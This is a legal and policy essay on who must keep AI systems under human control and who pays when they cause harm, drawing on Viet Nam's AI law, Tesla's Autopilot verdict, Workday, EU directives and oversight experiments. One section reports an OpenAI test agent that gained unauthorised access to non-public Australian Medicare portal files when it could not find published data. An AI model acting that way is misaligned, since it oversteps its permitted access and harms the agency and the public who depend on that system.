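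The other exemption covers force majeure and "tình thế cấp thiết" (urgent necessity). Force majeure is an event that nobody could foresee or overcome, such as an earthquake that destroys the operating theatre. A power outage that a working generator would have bridged does not qualify. The robot's inexplicable incision should not qualify either, even if the hospital argues that it was unforeseeable, because Article 29(2) exists for damage that happens despite proper use. Exempting such damage would leave the rule with little effect.

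In Vietnamese civil law, the second term means *necessity*, which applies when someone causes a smaller harm because there is no other way to avert a greater one. VGP translates it as "a state of emergency" and Viet Nam News as "emergency situations", which suggest floods or epidemics. If a surgeon stops the robot halfway through a dangerous movement and the patient is left with a VND 50 million injury instead of a fatal one, the hospital can plead necessity. The patient would answer that the Civil Code makes whoever created the danger pay, and that the danger came from the hospital's own robot.

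Under Article 29(4), a third party who hacks an AI system must pay for the damage, whether or not the system is high-risk. A deployer or provider that was at fault for letting the hacker in is liable together with the hacker ("liên đới"), so the injured person can collect the full amount from any one of them. For example, a patient might suffer VND 1 billion in damage, and a court might put 70% of the fault on the hacker, 20% on the hospital for keeping a factory password and 10% on the provider for a late security update. The patient can still collect the whole VND 1 billion from the hospital, which can then ask the provider for VND 100 million and the hacker for VND 700 million. If nobody finds the hacker, the hospital may bear VND 900 million of the loss, despite being only 20% at fault.

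If neither company was at fault, only the hacker owes anything, and the patient will probably get nothing. She would have received the full billion if the same robot had malfunctioned by itself. The hospital's reading is probably the better one, because the fault test for deployers of high-risk systems in Article 29(4) would make no sense if the hospital had to pay regardless of fault. The patient could still argue that it must pay because hacking is not among the exemptions in Article 29(3).

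### How a principle becomes evidence of carelessness

The retailer's order-cancelling agent is low-risk, so Article 29(2) does not apply to it. If each of the 3,000 customers paid VND 500,000 more for the same goods elsewhere, they lost VND 1.5 billion in total. Their simplest claim is for breach of contract, because they paid the retailer and it did not deliver. That claim can be decided without discussing human control. Human control becomes an issue when the retailer tries to pass the cost on to the software firm, or when the injured person has no contract with either company, such as a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot.

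In such a case, a court typically asks whether the company took as much care as a reasonable company would have. Article 4(2) can help answer that question even if it imposes no duty. It shows that the National Assembly considered an AI system that nobody can stop a danger worth guarding against, so a company can hardly claim that nobody foresaw the danger. The court then needs more specific evidence of what a careful company would have done, such as the product manual, a ministry's guidance, competitors' practices and the cost of a pause button. Conventus Law interprets the statute to mean that professionals should supervise AI actively and never rely on it blindly.

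When someone breaks a specific safety statute and injures a person it protects, courts in most American states treat the breach as negligence in itself. A provision that doesn't say who must comply is hard to use this way, because no particular person has broken it, but a lawyer can still offer it as evidence of what care requires. Common practice is also evidence, though courts need not accept it as sufficient. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, although few tug companies supplied them at the time.

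The claimant must also show that the missing precaution caused the loss. If the night staff would not have noticed the problem until 500 orders had been cancelled, a pause button would have saved only the other 2,500. The claim for missing human control is therefore worth VND 1.25 billion, not 1.5 billion.

Uncertainty about who had to act is a weaker objection to compensation than to a fine, because the loss has already happened and a court can divide it. Under Article 587 of the Civil Code, people who cause damage together are each liable to the injured person for all of it, and they divide the cost among themselves by degree of fault. If a court cannot determine how much each was at fault, they pay equal shares, which here would be VND 625 million each. But the court must first find that both companies contributed to the loss, since a principle addressed to everybody does not by itself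 make a company liable.

An injured person will rarely sue the employee who ignored an alarm, because the Civil Code makes an organisation pay for damage its staff cause in the course of their tasks. The organisation can then seek reimbursement from an employee who was at fault, so a nurse or night clerk, who is a *user* under the AI law, can still have to pay part of the compensation.

### How a Florida jury divided the fault

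*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how compensation is divided when the human in charge was plainly careless. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that the driver has to supervise. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), he bent down to look for his phone and went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked SUV that Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was badly hurt.

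In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. McGee was not a defendant, because he had already settled with the victims, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains. The law firm Hanson Bridgett gives the jury's figures for the losses, from which the rest follows:

1. The jury valued the losses of Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million and Angulo's at $70 million, together $129 million.
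2. Tesla's 33% of that is $42.57 million, or about $19.5 million for her estate and $23.1 million for Angulo.
3. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant and deter others.
4. Tesla therefore owes about $242.6 million.

McGee's 67% share is $86.43 million, which Reuters (2025) reports he will not pay. Florida law generally makes each wrongdoer pay only its own share, so Tesla does not have to cover McGee's. Under Florida's rule, the patient in Viet Nam would lose VND 330 million if a court assigned a third of the fault to a provider she could not collect from, but Article 29(2) puts that risk on the hospital.

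The claim against Tesla was largely about human control. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, lists three features that the plaintiffs said the car lacked: a limit on where Autopilot works, a camera to check that the driver is paying attention, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. The plaintiffs also complained of inadequate warnings. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes the ruling that let their main defect theories go to the jury.

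In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone caused the crash. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and Tesla said that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the collision. The Chamber of Commerce added that braking for objects outside the lane would make cars brake for threats that do not exist, and that manufacturers will abandon safety features if they have to pay when reckless people misuse them. These are good arguments against the braking theory, but they are less convincing on the camera and the warnings, because on the plaintiffs' account McGee's inattention came partly from how Tesla had designed and described Autopilot. If that is right, having a person legally in charge does not release a company from liability when it influences how closely that person pays attention.

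According to Marquette University Law School, most victims of fatal Autopilot crashes have been the drivers themselves. In most states, a driver who bore 67% of the fault, or his family, would have collected nothing from Tesla.

Viet Nam's law also has a gap when the driver is a private motorist. Private use does not make anyone a deployer, so if a listed driving system failed in a private car, Article 29(2) would not determine who pays. The injured person would have to rely on the Civil Code, which makes those in charge of motor vehicles pay for the harm the vehicles cause, even if they are not at fault.

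### What remains open in the Tesla case

District Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict on 20 February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The plaintiffs defended the verdict there in September (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November Tesla was still urging the court to vacate it (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

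Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia support Tesla. If the court does not overturn the verdict, they want it to remove the punitive damages or at least cut them to three times the compensation Tesla owes. Tesla has also argued for a limit equal to that compensation. If Tesla remains liable for $42.57 million, these are the possible totals:

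| Ruling on punitive damages | Punitive damages | Tesla's total |
|---|---|---|
| Award stands | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| Three times Tesla's share | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| Equal to Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| None | 0 | $42.57 million |

The cap is three times compensation, so its amount depends on which compensation figure is used. Using the full $129 million, the cap would be $387 million, well above what the jury awarded.

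Punitive damages raise the same problem of fair warning as fines do. Tesla says it had no fair notice that its conduct deserved punishment or how severe the punishment could be, and compares the award with a civil penalty of $21,000 per vehicle. The 33% share is easier to defend, because it pays for a loss that the victims would otherwise bear. A Florida bill that would have limited the liability of companies making advanced driving systems died in committee in March 2026.

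### The supplier as the employer's agent

Tesla sold its car directly to the driver who crashed it. But when a business harms people with software from another company, they often cannot identify the supplier, let alone sue it. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in a federal court in California, a job applicant is trying to hold the supplier, Workday, liable by arguing that it acted as the employers' agent.

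Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software, and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in 2023 for race, age and disability discrimination. Workday answered that it only supplied tools and that its customers did the hiring.

US anti-discrimination statutes count an employer's agents as employers. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let Mobley's case against Workday continue on that basis. She reasoned that, if Mobley's allegations were true, employers had delegated to Workday their traditional function of rejecting some candidates and moving others forward. A spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort applicants does not perform that function. The reasoning resembles the European court's in the SCHUFA case, where the company that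 calculated the score became responsible because its customers relied so heavily on the score. Employers remain liable for their own decisions even if Workday is also liable as their agent.

In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed Mobley to pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday had told the court that its software rejected 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period. Neither ruling decided whether the tools discriminate, and the case does not appear to have reached trial. The theory also depends on statutes that mention agents. It would not help the online retailer's customers, because the law of sales has no similar definition of a seller.

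### The supplier as the maker of a defective product

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, suppliers can be liable for defective products, which expressly include software and AI systems. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

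Under the EU directive, if a tool that ranks emergency patients puts someone last and he has a stroke while waiting, he can claim against the software firm as manufacturer. He can also claim against the model's developer if the defect was in the model. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, he can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. The hospital is not liable under the directive unless it substantially modified the tool, although national law may still make it pay for its own mistakes. The EU thus makes suppliers pay first, whereas Viet Nam starts with the deployer.

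A requirement of human control also matters most on this route. If a product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the person suffered, courts must presume that it was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. This presumption would probably apply to a high-risk tool that lacks the override required by Article 14 of the AI Act. But the Omnibus postponed that article to December 2027 for emergency triage. For the first year, patients will have to argue that they were entitled to expect an override, without a binding rule to cite.

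The directive does not reduce the manufacturer's liability because a third party contributed to the harm. If a court had applied it to the Key Largo crash and valued the losses at the same $129 million, Tesla would have owed all of it. McGee's 67% would have mattered only when Tesla asked him to contribute. (There would have been no punitive damages, and European courts award much less for grief and pain.)

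However, the directive covers only death, physical or medically recognised psychological injury, damage to private property, and loss of private data. It excludes purely financial losses, so it would not help the retailer's customers, and it would not support a claim like Mobley's based on discrimination alone.

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have applied to fault-based claims, including those against deployers. Claimants could have asked a court to order the disclosure of evidence about a high-risk system. If they proved that a company had breached a relevant duty of care, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's output. The breaches that would count against a provider included designing a system in a way that prevents effective human oversight. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw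 the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Claims against a careless deployer therefore still depend on the law of each member state.

### What contracts can and cannot shift

Conventus Law expects Viet Nam's rule to make companies rely on contractual risk allocation, indemnities and insurance. An *indemnity* is a promise to cover another party's losses. The hospital's contract has one, a full reimbursement clause that moves the VND 1 billion from the hospital to the provider.

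A contract between the hospital and the provider does not change what the hospital owes the patient, because two companies cannot sign away the rights of someone who is not part of their agreement. Even if the contract makes the provider responsible for all injuries, the hospital cannot tell her to collect her compensation from the provider instead. She can also still sue the provider for its own violation, even if the contract releases it from responsibility towards the hospital. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, manufacturers expressly cannot exclude their liability to injured people by contract. A manufacturer can agree in advance not to seek reimbursement from a small company that supplied a defective software component, but the injured person can still sue that company.

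Conventus Law's *Companies Developing and Using AI in Vietnam* warns that many companies still believe only the developer is responsible. It notes that a bank using a foreign credit-scoring system or an online shop using another company's chatbot may be a deployer. Such companies most need an indemnity when they are small and the supplier is large, but that is also when they are least able to negotiate one. A supplier's standard terms are more likely to limit what it pays than to promise reimbursement. Recourse under Article 29(2) depends on an agreement, so the deployers that most need one will often not have it.

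An indemnity can also weaken human control, since a hospital that expects the robot's provider to reimburse it fully has less financial reason to pay for an extra person to watch the robot. The provider can guard against this by promising to pay only if the hospital's staff supervised the robot as the manual requires. After an accident, the hospital and the provider would then argue about whether anyone could have supervised it that way.

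## Whether the party given the duty can exercise control

A contract can require hospital staff to supervise a surgical robot without making supervision possible. The surgeon at the console may be unable to tell a correct movement from a wrong one, or may have only half a second to stop it. Similarly, a legislature can assign the duty to a named party and threaten it with a heavy fine, but the threat cannot give that party the ability to recognize errors or the time to stop them if it lacks either.

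### What a party needs in order to control a system

One answer is to put the duty on whoever can carry it out. For human control, that party needs four things:

- *information*: it knows, or can find out, what the system is doing and where it tends to go wrong
- *authority*: it may change or stop a result without asking someone who might refuse
- *time*: it can act before the harm happens
- *technical means*: it has a working override, pause function or similar tool.

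The argument for this test is that the duty exists so that somebody actually controls the system. To do that, a party needs to see what the system is doing, and it needs the time, authority and means to intervene. The retailer's night staff could see the agent cancelling orders and had hours to react, but they had no authority or means to pause it. A penalty makes a party try harder, which helps if the party can buy or demand what it lacks. If it can't, someone can be blamed but the system remains uncontrolled.

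Guido Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed in the *Yale Law Journal* in 1972 that accident losses should fall on the party best placed to weigh the cost of an accident against the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the result. A duty of control needs a stricter test than this one for who pays, because a hospital can compensate a patient for a fault it had no way to prevent, but it cannot fulfil a duty to prevent that fault.

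The housing officer who receives 300 proposed refusals a day has 96 seconds for each file in an eight-hour day. If a real check takes ten minutes, she can do 48 a day, and the agency needs seven officers. A duty on her to check every file would be pointless, because she cannot hire six colleagues. The agency can do that, or send fewer files through the software.

### When several parties each have part of the capacity

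The main objection is that no single party has all four. The firm that sells the emergency ranking tool knows how it behaves across many hospitals. The hospital decides who may override it and how many nurses are on shift. The nurse can observe the patient directly.

The law can divide the duty among the parties, as Article 14 of the Vietnamese law does for high-risk systems. But human control can still fail when every party does its part. The software firm might supply a pause function that needs a manager's password, and the retailer might put a manager on call who has never received the password. Somebody therefore also has to test whether the parts work together, and the deployer is usually best placed to do so, because the product, the staff and the procedures are combined only in its workplace. Before the agent goes live, the test can be as simple as asking the night clerk to pause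 it.

A second objection is that a capacity test rewards companies for staying unable to exercise control. A hospital could decline the technical documentation and then plead ignorance. The EU's rule on successor providers comes close to encouraging this, since a chatbot company can escape the duty to help a successor by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms.

Whether a party can exercise control is best judged by the capacity it could have obtained at reasonable cost when it chose the arrangement. Anyone who puts a system into use could at least have decided not to. Italian courts effectively reasoned this way when they refused to excuse agencies that could not explain software they had bought. "Reasonable cost" is vague, and a rural clinic will find the standard harder to meet than a national health service will.

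This reply only partly answers the objection as it applies to monitoring. A company that searches its records for incidents will find some and may have to report them, so a company can avoid reporting by not searching. The law therefore needs to give companies a separate duty to search.

### How well people oversee AI in experiments

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restricted fully automated decisions, others required officials to keep their discretion, and others required meaningful human input. Green concluded from the research available at the time that people mostly could not do what these policies required, and that the policies helped agencies justify using flawed tools. He wanted agencies to show evidence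 that their planned oversight works, and to get approval through a democratic process, before adopting an algorithm.

Green's evidence predates the spread of chatbots, but later experiments mostly support him. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, tested 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul and colleagues, *The impact of human-AI interaction on discrimination*, 2025). Participants made hiring or lending choices with recommendations from either a generic AI that discriminated or one programmed to be fair.

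The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Their choices were less gender-biased with the fair AI, although their own prejudices still had an effect. In interviews, participants put their company's interests before fairness, and the study found that they needed guidance on when to override the AI.

These participants had the authority to disagree. A likely reason they did not is that discrimination is a pattern across many applicants, which is hard to detect when reviewing a few files at a time. The provider can run thousands of test cases and the bank can analyse a year of decisions, so they should have the duty to find such patterns.

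*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from a hiring experiment in the United States. In the experiment, 528 people chose between candidates for 16 occupations, with or without recommendations from a simulated AI. Participants selected candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI recommendations or unbiased ones. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, in up to 90% of cases. Some could still be swayed even when they thought the recommendations were poor.

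Training might help people control AI, and the EU's AI literacy rule partly relies on it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025), a preprint, reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all received 20 hours of AI training. One group saw correct chatbot advice on six written cases, while the other saw advice with deliberate errors in three of them. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%. The trial was small, and because it had no untrained group, it cannot show whether training helped. It does show that 20 hours was not enough to protect doctors from bad advice.

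Incentives also don't seem to stop people from following wrong AI answers, which matters for any law that relies on penalties. In a 2026 paper on what they call "cognitive surrender", Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave gave 1,372 people reasoning problems and an AI assistant whose answers they had secretly made right or wrong. In the first of three experiments, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the assistant was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. The pattern persisted under time pressure, and also when participants were paid for correct answers and given immediate feedback. The puzzles had no consequences for anyone else, so a loan officer might take more care.

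Using AI can also weaken people's ability to work without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths. In examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% before the centres introduced AI to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes, such as a heavier workload, may explain part of the fall. A hospital that counts on doctors to take over when the AI fails still has reason to make them practise without it.

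Human review can still be useful. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. But where people alone outperformed the AI, the combination did better still. Review is therefore most promising where the reviewer has information the system lacks, as when the emergency nurse sees that a patient has turned grey since the tool ranked him.

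Supervising an agent differs from reviewing recommendations because an agent may take hundreds of steps in a row. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use the company's coding agent. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. These figures suggest that experienced users stop checking every step and instead intervene when something looks wrong, although Anthropic sells the agent and the data do not show whether users interrupted at the right moments. This approach can work only if the agent has a usable stop function and somebody is watching.

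### When blame falls on the nearest human

A law that ignores these limits can misplace blame as well as fail to produce control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that responsibility for a failure often falls on a human operator who had limited control over the automated system. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

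One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors. Elish pointed out that automation had reduced their opportunities to practise and then returned control to them at the worst moment.

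The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 is a less clear example of the pattern. One of Uber's self-driving test cars hit her while its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone. US crash investigators named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. They also criticised Uber's safety assessment, its supervision of drivers and its failure to guard against complacency. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

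Vasquez had some control, since she could have watched the road and braked. But people can rarely watch a system for hours when it almost never needs them, and Uber was the party that could have designed the job around this. Elish's few cases do not establish how often the blame falls on the operator, and in Benavides v. Tesla the jury also held the manufacturer responsible. Still, her argument is a good reason to be wary of a rule that gives the duty of control to "the human in the loop".

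### Two laws that name the party outright

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 avoids this problem by not requiring the person in the driving seat to watch. Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. Each authorised vehicle must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, typically the manufacturer or software company, with general responsibility for keeping the vehicle up to the legal standard. To hold this duty, the entity must be of good repute, have good financial standing and be capable of competently meeting its obligations.

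The person in the vehicle, the *user-in-charge*, is generally immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives itself. The vehicle may prompt the user to take over, but it must give them enough time and deal safely with a user who does not respond. Once that period ends, the user is responsible for the driving again. For journeys without a user-in-charge, the Act provides for a licensed operator that must detect and respond to problems. In 2025, the Government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

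Regulators can order the company to correct faults and can fine it. These powers suit the company's position, because it can change the software in every car. The Act does not help drivers whose cars only assist them and still need constant supervision, and the evidence on attention is most worrying for these drivers.

California's 2026 law on AI-only firing decisions puts the duty on the employer, who may not leave the decision to AI alone. The employer is a sensible choice because it has the authority to dismiss people, decides how much time a manager gets for each case, and can ask a supervisor for facts that the software never received. It may still need the vendor to explain the software's score.

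A ban on firing by AI alone does not settle how much the manager has to do, and the tests of meaningful involvement in data protection law have the same problem. Under an earlier bill, SB 7, an employer that relied primarily on software to discipline or dismiss someone would have needed a human reviewer to examine the output and collect other relevant information, such as personnel files or a supervisor's evaluation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025. The experiments suggest that collecting the other information is the more valuable task, because it gives the reviewer something to compare with the score.

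The difference between the two laws makes sense given how much time a person has to intervene. A car at 70 mph covers about 31 metres a second, so a passenger who was not watching cannot be its safeguard, whereas a dismissal can wait a week for someone to review it.

### An OpenAI agent on an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release, without the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The agent was supposed to use published statistics, but when it had trouble finding the answer, it gained unauthorised access to non-public files on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a Services Australia portal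 for aggregate health data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual medical records.

In the Vietnamese law's terms, OpenAI was the developer, and arguably also the deployer because it ran the agent under its own control for its own work. No customer or outside provider was involved, so the usual dispute between companies does not arise. The affected parties were Services Australia and the researchers who lost access when the portal later went offline.

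Only OpenAI could set the agent's limits. It chose the task, the safeguards and the agent's internet access. News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that the company added network restrictions and monitoring afterwards. OpenAI has not shown that these measures would have prevented the breach, but it was able to impose them.

OpenAI also had the records needed to notice what had happened, but at first nobody did. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, dates the breach to the early hours of 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after a review covering "billions" of training and evaluation runs, more than any human team could read. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports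 that, in the week before a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI said it was using AI models and about 7,000 dedicated processors to review some 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Human oversight at this scale means people directing automated monitoring, and few parties other than the developer have the data or the money to do it.

Services Australia could secure its portal or take it offline. The portal was dated and had a weakness, and the agency's systems did not detect the intrusion. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would look into this failure. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the hearing that Australian organisations should invest more in protecting their websites. That is sound advice, but it does not shift the duty of control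 to the agency, which had no means of stopping the agent and did not know it existed.

Reporting shows most clearly where the time went. Ninety-two days passed between the breach and the day the Prime Minister's office heard of it:

| Period | Days | Who could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's internal record (19 June to 12 August) | Up to 54 | OpenAI |
| Internal record to first notice (12 August to 10 September) | 29 | OpenAI |
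| First notice to the Prime Minister's office (10 to 19 September) | 9 | Services Australia and the minister's office, with a better-addressed notice from OpenAI |

OpenAI sent its notice at 2.42 a.m. to an inbox for tips from the public, and the agency's staff first saw it the following afternoon. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. A 72-hour deadline like Viet Nam's for urgent incidents, starting on 12 August, would have required OpenAI to report by 15 August. Only a duty to look, not a reporting deadline, could have shortened the first 54 days.

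The agency also depended on OpenAI for the facts. The email of 10 September said OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, and a ministerial briefing repeated this eight days later. *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the apology OpenAI published on 28 September, revised that account, and A News reports that the new version included credentials among the material accessed. A reporting duty needs to require corrections as well as a first notice.

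### What the Australian inquiries have concluded

The government had its own departments and agencies carry out a rapid review, and accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November 2026. It has not published the review's findings, so there is no official public conclusion about who was at fault. Kwon agreed at the parliamentary hearing that the breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email.

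The Australian Federal Police said it had received no formal report of a crime over OpenAI's Medicare breach, had not opened an investigation and saw no need for further action at this stage, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), says it is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament they would welcome a reporting law and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to report breaches.

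Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes several recommendations that would change this. One is that the government should consider mandatory reporting of safety incidents within a fixed time. Another is that it should explore protections for developers that disclose incidents and near misses, which would reduce developers' incentive not to look for them. The government also plans to introduce legislation in 2027 to set up an AI safety regulator with powers to impose penalties.

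Bot Mutiny quotes a proposal for a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit it if a model it had developed behaved harmfully and the company had not taken "reasonable steps" to prevent this. The offence would place the duty on the developer and limit it to what the developer could reasonably do, much as a capacity test would. A developer that chose not to monitor its agents could hardly defend itself by saying it did not know what they were doing. The offence would be harder to apply if another company had removed the model's safeguards before using it, because the court would have to decide how far the developer should have anticipated the removal.

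Laws designed for products may not cover an incident like this. The EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI's agent was in an internal test, yet it was acting on live government websites. Article 4(2) of the Vietnamese law covers development but does not specify who must supervise it.

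### How the work could be divided

The table below proposes tasks for each party based on what it can normally do or could equip itself to do. It does not state current law. An organisation with several roles takes on the tasks of each, so in the Medicare case OpenAI would have had both the developer's and the deployer's tasks. A provider or deployer that cannot get what it needs for its tasks should not sell or use the system.

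| Role | Design | Monitoring | Intervention | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Limit what the model can do and reach; test it for patterns of error | Search its own training and test runs for incidents; study failures others report | Stop its own runs; correct or withdraw the model | Tell providers about known limits; notify authorities and victims of incidents in its own runs |
| Provider | Build in logs, an override and a pause function that ordinary staff can use | Track faults across all customers | Repair the product, disable a function or recall it | Warn every deployer; report serious faults to the authorities |
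| Deployer | Choose suitable uses; set workloads, staffing and permissions; test the whole arrangement | Analyse results over time and how often staff disagree with the system | Keep someone on duty who can pause it; have a way to work without it | Notify the provider, the authorities and the people affected |
| User | Point out screens or procedures that do not work | Notice errors visible in the case at hand | Correct a result or pause the system, if given the authority and the time | Tell the deployer promptly |
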